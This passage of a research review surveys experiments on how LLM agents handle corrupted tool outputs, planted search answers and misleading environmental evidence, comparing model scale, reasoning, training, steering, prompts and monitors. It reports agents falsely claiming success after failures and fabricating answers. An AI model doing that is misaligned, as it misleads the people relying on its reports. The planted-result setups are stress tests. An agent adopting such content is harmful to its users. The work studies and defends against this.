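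In arithmetic, the same correlation is only −0.18. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solve 93 to 94% of the problems unaided, yet GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8% of the plausible errors and Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3%. GPT-OSS-120B gave the corrupted answer on every logarithm problem in every run, while the much smaller Muse Glimmer did so 9.3% of the time. A model's family therefore predicts its behaviour with the code executor better than its size or arithmetic skill does. One possible reason is that developers train their models differently to use such tools, but the experiment can't show this.

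### A bigger model that copies its tool more closely

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found what looks like the opposite trend. They gave agents a graph neural network, a program that had learned to sort research papers into 40 subject areas using the citations between them. Nobody corrupted this tool, but it was right on only about 48% of the papers they sampled. Agents built on the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 gave the same label as the tool 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the 3B version and 98% for the 7B version.

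Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more to the tool. But copying the tool was usually a good idea, since the 7B model labelled only about 26% of the papers correctly without it. The 1.5B model disagreed with the tool more often, which left it 12 to 28 points less accurate than the tool alone. So deferring made the larger models more accurate, at least up to the tool's own level.

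More worryingly, in 83% of the queries the 7B agent made a single call and never checked the anomaly score, which was meant to flag labels that were likely to be wrong. It had enough calls left to request the score. The instructions told agents to consult the tool, and all the models are small and from 2024, so the trend from 1.5B to 7B is weak evidence about larger models.

### Four frontier models

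Yang and colleagues tried four larger models on 90 of their search questions, with one run per question. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct without search | Saw the planted answer | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

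These models gave up far fewer correct answers than the original 14, whose override rate in search averaged 56.4%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the rate fell from 76.4% for nano to 66.0% for mini and 36.5% for the full model. The full model's rate is only roughly comparable, because it answered fewer questions and needed only one correct attempt without search to count as knowing the answer, but the drop of about 30 points from mini is hard to dismiss.

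The sample is too small to rank the four models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. On the full set of questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than all four, with a lower adoption rate (41.1%) and a lower override rate (21.3%).

The adoption rate also does not show how often an agent saw the planted answer. Claude Sonnet 5 saw it on only 54 of the 90 questions, probably because it sometimes answered without searching. Its adoption rate is the highest of the four, but it gave the planted answer on about 32 questions, the same number as Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 gave it on 39 and Grok 4.6 on 44. An agent that searches less sees fewer false results, but it also benefits less from correct ones.

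Even a strong model has little basis for rejecting a wrong result about a fact it can't know. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.6 models passed on most of the wrong database counts. Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, and the rates may not apply to them.

### One bad result or a lasting fault

How much a stronger model helps also depends on how long the fault lasts. Zhang and colleagues corrupted only one search result in some of their HotpotQA runs and every result in others. GPT-4o handled a single bad first result well. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single bad first result caused a large share of the damage caused by corrupting every result.

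When every result was misleading, GPT-4o lost this advantage and scored 2.8 F1, no better than Qwen. GPT-4o is an old model and answered only 100 questions, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error.

The Qwen result doesn't fit well with the earlier result for a milder fault, in which the same model kept about three quarters of a working tool's benefit after one misleading search. Zhang and colleagues scored the two comparisons differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

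The stronger model, GPT-4.1, also recovered more often than Llama-3.3-70B in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, where only one result was false. A developer who upgrades the model can therefore expect better protection against an occasional bad page, but the upgrade may not help at all if a database returns the wrong count every time.

### Does reasoning help?

Some models come in a reasoning version, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Two experiments compared reasoning versions with the ordinary versions of the same models, and their results seem to conflict.

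Yang and colleagues found that reasoning lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of plausible errors by 18.8 points with search, 9.7 with the sub-agent and 12.8 with the code executor. For Qwen3-235B, the reductions were 18.0, 3.1 and 18.7 points, respectively. Reasoning also lowered adoption of cruder errors, except for Qwen3-30B with the code executor, where adoption rose by 4.1 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

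Kraishan compared the reasoning and non-reasoning versions in three pairs of models. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 14.3). They also recovered 2.4 points less often, but that difference is well within chance. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0 for DeepSeek. So even within the Qwen3 family, reasoning seems to help in one experiment and hurt in the other.

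Yang and colleagues measured whether the wrong value ended up in the final answer, while Kraishan counted only doubts that the agent wrote down. Kraishan's measure may therefore miss a reasoning model that deals with a fault but says less about it. Kraishan's 9.3-point figure also covers all four kinds of fault, three of which came with an error message, so it isn't specific to silent errors.

Kraishan also found that, after a fault, the reasoning versions were 10.4 points more likely to make a call different from the one that had gone wrong. This difference is hard to interpret because the measure counts both agents that adapt to the fault and agents that overlook a wrong value and move on to the next step.

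The tasks probably also matter. A model that reasons can redo a sum and get its own answer. Reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 65.6% to 87.6% without the tool. But a model can't work out an account balance or a car's fuel level by reasoning, and these are the kind of values Kraishan's agents had to judge. The sub-agent results fit this explanation because reasoning can't recover a document the model hasn't read, and the reductions there were the smallest. The search results fit it less well. Reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy without search by only 1.8 points, yet adoption fell by 18.8 points, so reasoning must also have changed how the model handled the conflict.

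Reasoning can also make almost no difference, as with the DeepSeek models in Panthi and Abdelfattah's trials.

### Training a model to resist

Yang and colleagues also tried to train resistance into three models, using search questions separate from the ones in the test. They used four recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example runs, here 194 successful runs with correct search results.
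- SFT with recovery adds 64 runs in which an agent resisted a corrupted result.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same corrupted result and makes the one that resists more likely than the one that adopts it.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model try each question several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. The reward was for a correct answer, whether or not the search results were corrupted.

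In each cell of this table, the first number is accuracy with correct search results, and the second is how often the model adopts plausible errors. Good training would keep the first high and lower the second.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT with recovery | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 91.6 / 81.9 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 83.5 / 80.9 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
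| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 88.3 / 61.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

DPO was the only training method that lowered adoption in all three models without a large loss of accuracy, but it lowered adoption by about five points at most. GRPO preserved accuracy and barely changed adoption. SFT raised adoption and reduced accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B. In Gemma, it lowered adoption by six points but also reduced accuracy by seven. By the break-even formula used for the prompts, search results would have to be wrong more than half the time for Gemma's lower adoption to outweigh its lost accuracy.

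Even these small gains are uncertain. The untrained GPT-OSS-20B adopted 68.8% of the errors in this test and 81.4% in the main experiment, which handled searches differently. That gap is larger than any reduction from training.

The training was also small in scale, with a few hundred examples for SFT and DPO and only a small set of added parameters adjusted. All three models learned from Qwen3-30B's runs, which may be partly why SFT worked so badly for GPT-OSS-20B. A developer with far more data might do better, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested.

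They also tried on-policy distillation on Gemma-4-12B. In this method, the model writes its own answers and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities for each word. They trained three versions, which differed in how many training examples contained corrupted tool results.

| Corrupted share of training | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption | Runs that saw the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
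| Untrained | 93.1 | 79.1 | 359 of 418 |
| 10% | 71.8 | 80.6 | 175 of 418 |
| 25% | 73.0 | 82.2 | 180 of 418 |
| 80% | 58.6 | 81.3 | 91 of 418 |

Training seems to have taught the model to avoid searching rather than to judge what it found. Across all 418 questions, the planted answer appeared in about 68% of the untrained model's answers and 18% after the heaviest training. That drop is misleading on its own, because the trained model still adopted the planted answer as readily as before when it saw it. The model also lost over a third of its accuracy with correct results.

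### Changing a model's activations

The simple classifier described earlier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the code executor had returned a correct or a corrupted number. Yang and colleagues tried to use the difference in activity to change the model's behaviour, a method called activation steering.

For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations after corrupted and correct outputs on 200 problems. This average difference is a direction that represents "this output is corrupted". They then added the direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations while it solved 100 other problems. At $\alpha = 1$, they added exactly the average difference.

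| Model | Strength | Accuracy, correct outputs | Adoption, corrupted outputs | Accuracy, corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 |
| | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 |
| | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 |
| | 1 | 24 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 |
| | 1 | 87 | 31 | 27 |

With a mild push, Qwen3-30B adopted 13 fewer wrong outputs and solved six more problems, with no loss when the tool worked. With a full-strength push, it adopted almost nothing, but only because it had stopped working properly. It solved only 10 of the 100 problems even when the code executor was correct.

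The other two models gained little or lost accuracy. Gemma's results also suggest that the direction doesn't simply represent doubt. Pushing Gemma at half strength in the opposite direction should have made it more trusting, but it adopted about as many wrong outputs (29) and got 36 problems right instead of 17.

Steering pushes the model the same way whether the tool's output is correct or wrong. A harness could instead act only when the classifier flags a problem. That would require access to the model's activations, which developers don't have when they use a model through a company's API.

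### Training for errors that the tool reports

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) got much larger gains, but mostly on a different problem. They injected failures into records of tool use, had GPT-5 write a recovery from each one, and trained four models on more than 50,000 of the resulting runs. PALADIN also helps the agent while it works, by matching each detected error to the most similar case in a bank of more than 55 example failures and applying the recovery listed there.

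This table shows the percentage of failures each model recovered from. CRITIC is a rival method, which the researchers approximated by giving the agent access to recovery instructions 70% of the time.

| Model | Untrained | Training without the lookup | CRITIC | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.75 | 61.4 | 76.34 | 89.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.68 | 73.3 | 81.74 | 94.67 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87 | 81.2 | 89.91 | 96.08 |
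| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.83 | 48.6 | 63.44 | 79.77 |

(The paper's abstract gives 89.86 for Gemma.) Training alone roughly doubled the recovery rate, or did better, in most of these models. But CRITIC beat training alone in all four, so advice at the moment of failure seems to matter at least as much. PALADIN also cut the share of failures after which Gemma falsely claimed success from 71% to about 17%.

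The scores may overstate PALADIN's performance, because GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries for the training data, and graded the results using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies.

Little of this applies to silent errors. Vuddanti and colleagues list timeouts, API exceptions, malformed outputs and inconsistent outputs as the failures they address, and only inconsistent outputs could include a well-formed wrong value. PALADIN also can't start the lookup until it has detected an error, and a wrong price for a chair comes with no error to look up.

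Reinforcement learning can also teach recovery from reported errors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, took the calls a model got wrong during training, added a realistic error message, and had the model practise several ways of continuing. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate rose by 5.7 points, and its overall accuracy on a test of long tool-use conversations rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. Here too, the model always received an error message.

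*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. Six of these occurred while a tool was running, with the first call returning a timeout, a rate limit error, a login failure, a server error, malformed JSON or a message that a parameter was no longer valid. None of these six was a silent error, since even malformed JSON fails to parse.

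Larger models weren't reliably better at handling these faults. Accuracy fell by 29.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 25.0 for the 14B version and 37.7 for the 32B version. Training mattered more, as the next table shows for four versions of the same 3B model. Its figures for accuracy after a fault are calculated from the reported drops.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | No fault | First call fails |
|---|---|---|
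| No tool-use training | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 |

The disturbed tasks contained typing errors, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no failed calls. Even so, training on them closed about 27% of the performance gap that runtime faults caused in the model trained on clean tasks. Part of that gain only offset the harm from training on clean tasks, which had made the model worse at handling faults than it was with no tool-use training. Supervised fine-tuning was especially harmful, and the resulting model almost never recovered from faults.

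Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. After a failed call, the model trained on clean tasks gave up without retrying in 380 runs, compared with about 240 for the model trained on disturbed tasks. Persistence helps when a server times out once, but not when every call returns the same silent error.

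## How much does a defence add compared with a stronger model?

On tasks with silent errors, a defence can add more than a stronger model, and the two often work best together. In the largest comparison, researchers tested nine models with and without a prompt warning of tool failures. When a tool returned one bad result, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the prompt and 43.25% with it, while the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 completed about 9% either way. But a stronger model completes more tasks when the tools work, so it usually adds more overall if errors are rare.

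A fair comparison between a defence and a stronger model has to vary both on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues' prompt trials are a small example. Telling GPT-5.4 nano to verify its results lowered the share of wrong code outputs it adopted from 60.4% to 31.3%, compared with 48.8% for the larger GPT-5.4 mini without the instruction.

### How ToolMaze works

Zhu and colleagues designed ToolMaze to test whether agents can find another way to finish a task when a tool fails. Each task has a graph of tool calls, where an arrow from one call to another means that the second needs the first one's output. For example, when an agent has to convert a share price to euros, an arrow leads from the price lookup to the conversion. The researchers made 100 tasks for each of four graph shapes.

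| Graph | Alternatives | Average calls | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| One substitute | One tool can replace another tool, or several | 5.8 | 2 |
| Two routes | One series of tools can replace another series | 6.7 | 2 |
| Several branches | At least two points with alternatives | 11.0 | 6 |

The researchers built each graph first, then had a language model write a user request to match it. A second model worked out the tool calls from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if the second model's answer matched the graph. Because they know every valid route through a task, they can check whether an agent that left the usual route found another valid one.

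Each task has five versions, one without a fault and four with a fault that is either loud or silent and affects either the first call to a tool or every call. A loud fault might be "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" if it affects only the first call, or "410 Tool Permanently Removed" if it affects every call. A silent fault might be a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a total of ten above a list of two items.

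A language model wrote ToolMaze's silent faults and was told to make them detectable with common sense or basic logic. The benchmark therefore tests errors that an attentive agent could notice, and its results may not apply to subtler ones, such as a wrong price that looks normal.

The agent can succeed after a one-time fault by calling the same tool again, but after a lasting fault it has to switch to an alternative. A single chain has no alternatives, so there the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the failure.

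### What the prompt changed

Zhu and colleagues' standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and to take every fact from a tool. The failure-aware prompt keeps these rules and adds that tools may fail and that different combinations of tools may do the same job. It tells the agent to "consider whether the returned data is coherent and usable for the next step", and to stop and say which step failed if no tool can do a required step.

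This table shows the percentage of tasks that eight of the models completed. The "gap closed" column is calculated from these figures for one-time silent errors. If $S_0$ is the success rate without the prompt, $S_1$ the rate with it and $S_c$ the rate without a fault, the share of the gap that the prompt closes is

$$\frac{S_1-S_0}{S_c-S_0}$$

| Model | No fault | One-time silent error, standard prompt | One-time silent error, failure-aware prompt | Gap closed | Lasting silent error, standard → failure-aware |
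|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.50 | 6.25 | 7.50 | 4% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 | 3.25 | 9.50 | 16% | 2.25 → 6.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25 | 4.75 | 11.25 | 17% | 4.75 → 8.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 | 9.50 | 9.25 | None | 7.25 → 9.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 12.00 | 25.50 | 23% | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 6.75 | 43.25 | 57% | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 8.00 | 14.75 | 10% | 8.50 → 17.00 |
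| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 5.75 | 27.75 | 31% | 6.00 → 25.25 |

The ninth model, GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of tasks with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the failure-aware prompt, averaged over all four kinds of fault.

With the standard prompt, seven of the eight models completed between 3% and 10% of tasks after a one-time silent error, however well they did without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best on tasks without errors but slightly worse than MiniMax-M2.7 on tasks with this error. Each figure is based on 400 tasks, so gaps of less than about four points could easily be chance, and general ability seems to have made little difference here.

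The prompt also helped with some loud errors. When a loud error occurred once, Claude completed 49.0% of tasks with the standard prompt and 75.5% with the failure-aware one, almost as many as without a fault. Claude could evidently recover from such errors, but often didn't unless the prompt mentioned them.

Part of the improvement comes from telling agents what counts as success. The standard prompt never told agents that they could stop, which was the right response on single chains with a lasting silent error. Gemini's success on those chains rose from 5% to 54%. Sethi and colleagues similarly found that agents fabricated much less once they had an explicit way to report failure. But permission to stop can't explain why Gemini's success also rose from 2% to 41% on single chains with a one-time silent error, where the agent had to finish the task.

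For some models, the gain from the prompt depended heavily on the graph. After a one-time silent error, the prompt raised Claude's success from 0% to 8% on single chains but from 9% to 51% on tasks with one substitute tool. In both cases, repeating the call would have been enough to recover. Perhaps a second tool that does the same job gives the agent something to compare the bad result with, though the experiment didn't test this.

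The experiment also can't show how often the prompt makes agents reject correct results, because Zhu and colleagues describe using it only on tasks with faults. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with the highest average success with the prompt, also generated the tasks, which may have given them an advantage. Claude's average was close behind, although it didn't generate the tasks.

### Does the prompt help only models that can already use it?

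Of the eight models in the table, the four with the lowest scores on clean tasks gained at most 6.5 points from the prompt after a one-time silent error. The other four gained between 6.75 and 36.5 points. A model may need to be fairly capable before the prompt helps it much, but capability isn't enough, because GLM-5.1 scored higher than Gemini on clean tasks and gained less than a fifth as much. The correlation between clean score and gain is 0.60, which is weak evidence with so few models.

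Some of this pattern is unavoidable because Qwen3.6-27B fails more than half of the tasks even when every tool works, so it has less to recover. The prompt closed 17% of Qwen's gap, a larger share than it closed for GLM-5.1.

The next table compares the effects of changing the prompt, changing the model and doing both. It shows the change in percentage points after a one-time silent error, relative to the first model with the standard prompt.

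| Change of model | Prompt alone | New model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.25 | −2.75 | +33.75 |
| Qwen3.6-27B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +6.50 | +7.25 | +20.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-397B | +1.25 | −3.00 | +3.25 |

In every row, the combined change is larger than the sum of the separate changes, though the first row is an extreme case. A developer who tested only the prompt on MiniMax, or only the switch to Gemini, would have concluded that it didn't work. The two Qwen3.5 models scored almost the same on clean tasks, so the larger model in that row wasn't much better at the work.

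The abstract calls recovery a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting". This is too strong for prompting, since a few sentences of instructions closed more than half of Gemini's gap and nearly a third of Claude's. The main text more accurately describes the prompt as a partial remedy. No model in the table completed as many tasks with a silent error as without one, and the prompt didn't measurably improve MiniMax-M2.7's results with either kind of silent error.

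### Where "3.66 times slower" comes from

The abstract also reports that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion does. Zhu and colleagues measured fault tolerance by the recovery rate, the share of runs with a fault in which the agent responded validly, by repeating the call, taking an alternative route or stopping with good reason. A run counted as a recovery even if the agent later failed the task.

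With the failure-aware prompt, agents recovered from 81.4% of one-time loud errors and 38.1% of lasting ones. For silent errors, the rates were about 27.7% and 17.6%. The average difference between loud and silent errors is 37 points, the drop reported in the abstract. Agents also struggled with lasting loud errors, so part of the difficulty is knowing what to do after a retry fails.

For the six open-weight models, the researchers then fitted a line to each measure:

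$$\text{score}=a+b\log_{10}N$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters, so $b$ is the number of points gained when a model is ten times larger. The slope was 17.85 for task completion without a fault and 4.88 for the recovery rate, and

$$\frac{17.85}{4.88}\approx 3.66$$

This is a ratio of two slopes, each based on six models from four developers, so it's much less precise than two decimal places suggest. The models differ in training and design as well as size. Only Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B are two sizes of the same model. The fitted line predicts that the larger one should complete about 19 percentage points more of the clean tasks, but it completed 0.5 points more in one set of runs and 6.5 more in the other. Most of the slope must therefore come from differences between model families.

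The fit also leaves out the closed models because their sizes aren't public. These include Gemini and Claude, the models that the prompt helped most in the table above. The figure describes a rough pattern among six models and is a poor basis for predicting what a larger model will do.

Zhu and colleagues also measured wasted effort. If an agent needed at least $c^*$ calls to finish after the first faulty result and used $c$, the cost of its recovery was

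$$1-\frac{c^*}{\max(c,c^*)}\cdot S$$

where $S$ is 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't. An agent that used eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. For Claude with one-time loud errors, the average cost fell from 0.49 to 0.23 with the prompt. However, every failed run has a cost of 1, however few calls it used, so much of this drop simply reflects the higher success rate.

### Warnings on top of the prompt

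Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors provide a second comparison on ToolMaze. The monitors attach a note to suspicious results and usually list other tools to try. Agents in both conditions had the failure-aware prompt. The figures below are tasks completed out of 80.

| Family | Cheaper model, no notes | Stronger model, no notes | Cheaper model, notes | Stronger model, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
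| DeepSeek V4 (Flash, Pro) | 14 | 13 | 27 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.7 (Plus, Max) | 3 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

In both model families, the cheaper model with notes completed far more tasks than the stronger one without them. Using the stronger model made almost no difference without notes, and with notes it helped only in the Qwen family.

These tasks used only the two most complex graph shapes and only silent errors, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

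Pro also wasn't stronger than Flash on these tasks. In six comparisons on ToolMaze tasks with faults, Flash completed 83 of 411 runs without notes and Pro completed 82. Some of these comparisons reused the same tasks. On 57 tasks without faults, Flash completed 38 and Pro 36. The DeepSeek row therefore shows that the notes helped two models of similar ability at these tasks, but it provides little evidence of what a real upgrade would achieve.

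In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, V4 Pro completed 9.5% of tasks with silent errors on the same two graph shapes when given the standard prompt, and 17.0% with the failure-aware one. Panthi and Abdelfattah found almost the same rate for V4 Pro with the failure-aware prompt, 16.3% on a sample of 80 tasks, and adding the notes raised it to 28.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which handles silent errors better than V4 Pro, completed 23.3% of these tasks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the failure-aware prompt and no notes. V4 Pro with notes therefore did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 without them, though the samples and settings differ and the gap of five points could be chance.

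The notes may also help models that benefit little from a general warning. MiniMax-M2.7 gained almost nothing from the failure-aware prompt, but its successor, M3, went from 5 to 20 completed tasks when it received notes as well as the prompt. The notes usually identify both the error and an alternative tool, which an agent given only the prompt has to find itself.

### Changing the harness instead of the model

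A developer can also keep the model and change the harness. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on EnvTrustBench, a set of 55 cases from 11 kinds of work, such as restoring a backup or choosing where to upload a report. In each case, the agent comes across a misleading claim in a source such as a web page, an old note or a tool's output, but it can also reach evidence that the claim is false.

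In one case, a diagnostic tool reports that a service has frozen and recommends switching to a recovery mode. The service's current status and health check show that no switch is needed. The agent must record its decision and fails if it chooses the recovery mode.

The researchers call the share of such failures the environmental misgrounding rate:

$$\text{EMR}=\frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\times 100\%$$

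$N_{\text{false}}$ is the number of runs in which the agent completed the wrong action the claim suggested, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of runs that ended in either that action or the correct one. This rate covers only cases where the agent could have checked the claim, whereas the adoption rate also includes cases where it had no way to find the truth. Agents failed in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%.

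The table shows the rate for each combination. A dash means that the researchers didn't test it.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-5.1 | Harness developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.6 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 55.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| OpenClaw | 96.4 | 89.5 | 84.4 | – |
| OpenCode | 94.2 | 86.9 | 86.2 | – |
| Codex | – | 67.3 | – | 88.7 (GPT-5.5) |
| Gemini CLI | – | 75.3 | – | 85.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

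For the three models that ran in the same three harnesses, average scores range from 85.3% to 90.1% by harness and from 80.9% to 95.4% by model. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most.

The rest of the table makes that conclusion less certain. Qwen3.6-Plus's failure rate varied by 22 points across the five harnesses, more than the gap between the three model averages. It failed much less often in Codex and Gemini CLI than in the others. Nearly half of that difference comes from one kind of task, choosing login software for a service, where its failure rate was 8% and 16% in those two harnesses and at least 92% in the other three. The harness can evidently affect the failure rate a great deal for some tasks, but the cause isn't clear.

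Stronger models also didn't consistently fail less often. GPT-5.5 failed more often than Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often than Qwen3.6-Plus in Gemini CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, but it ran only in Claude Code, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. On one type of task, deciding whether to start a database migration, Claude never failed in 25 runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed every time in the same harness. In one run that the researchers examined, Claude read a downloaded script, saw that running it would overwrite the decision, and checked the current records first.

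Comparing harnesses doesn't isolate the effect of a defence, because harnesses differ in their instructions and tools as well as their safeguards. Sheng and colleagues read the code of the four open-source harnesses and found that all of them could block a risky action, such as running a command, but none could force the agent to verify a claim before acting on it. Gemini CLI and OpenClaw both had some guidance on checking evidence, yet Qwen3.6-Plus failed 14 points more often in OpenClaw than in Gemini CLI.

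The rates depend on how the researchers made the cases. They used the results of each round of tests to guide the next, and they warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often deployed agents fail. Small differences between combinations are also unreliable. A leaderboard dated 7 May 2026 on the project's website, EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, reports the same total number of failures, but its rates for individual combinations differ from the paper's by up to 4.7 points.

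### What would a fair comparison need?

All these comparisons use tasks with a fault or a misleading claim, so they don't measure what a stronger model adds when everything works. The table gives estimates of overall success for two of the ToolMaze models if 5% of tasks have a one-time silent error. The estimates assume that the failure-aware prompt doesn't change success on clean tasks.

| Set-up | Clean tasks | Tasks with a silent error | Overall |
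|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25 | 4.75 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the prompt | 42.25 | 11.25 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 5.75 | 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt | 77.00 | 27.75 | 74.5 |

Switching from Qwen to Claude raises overall success by 33 points, almost all of them from tasks without a fault. The prompt adds 0.3 points to Qwen and 1.1 to Claude. Adding the prompt to Qwen would raise overall success more than switching to Claude only if at least 86% of tasks had a fault. The prompt is only a few sentences long, so a developer can also do both.

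However, ToolMaze's success rates don't distinguish false answers from unfinished tasks. If false answers are much worse than unfinished tasks, these figures may understate the value of a defence.

A fair comparison would give each set-up the same budget per task. If the stronger model costs five times as much to run, it should be compared with the cheaper model plus a defence and whatever else the remaining money can buy, such as more reasoning or a second attempt. Both models should also be run with and without the defence, on clean and faulty tasks, because the ToolMaze results show that a defence can work on one model and fail on another. The cost of the defence should include the cost of the labour to write and maintain it.

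None of these three studies compared adding a defence with using a stronger model. Panthi and Abdelfattah came closest, since they recorded what their runs cost. The main trial cost at most $15.46 for 640 runs, or about 2.4 cents each, and in a separate trial the notes raised costs by 7%. But they compared that expense with the cost of a second model as reviewer, not a stronger agent, and they didn't record how much time people spent building the system.
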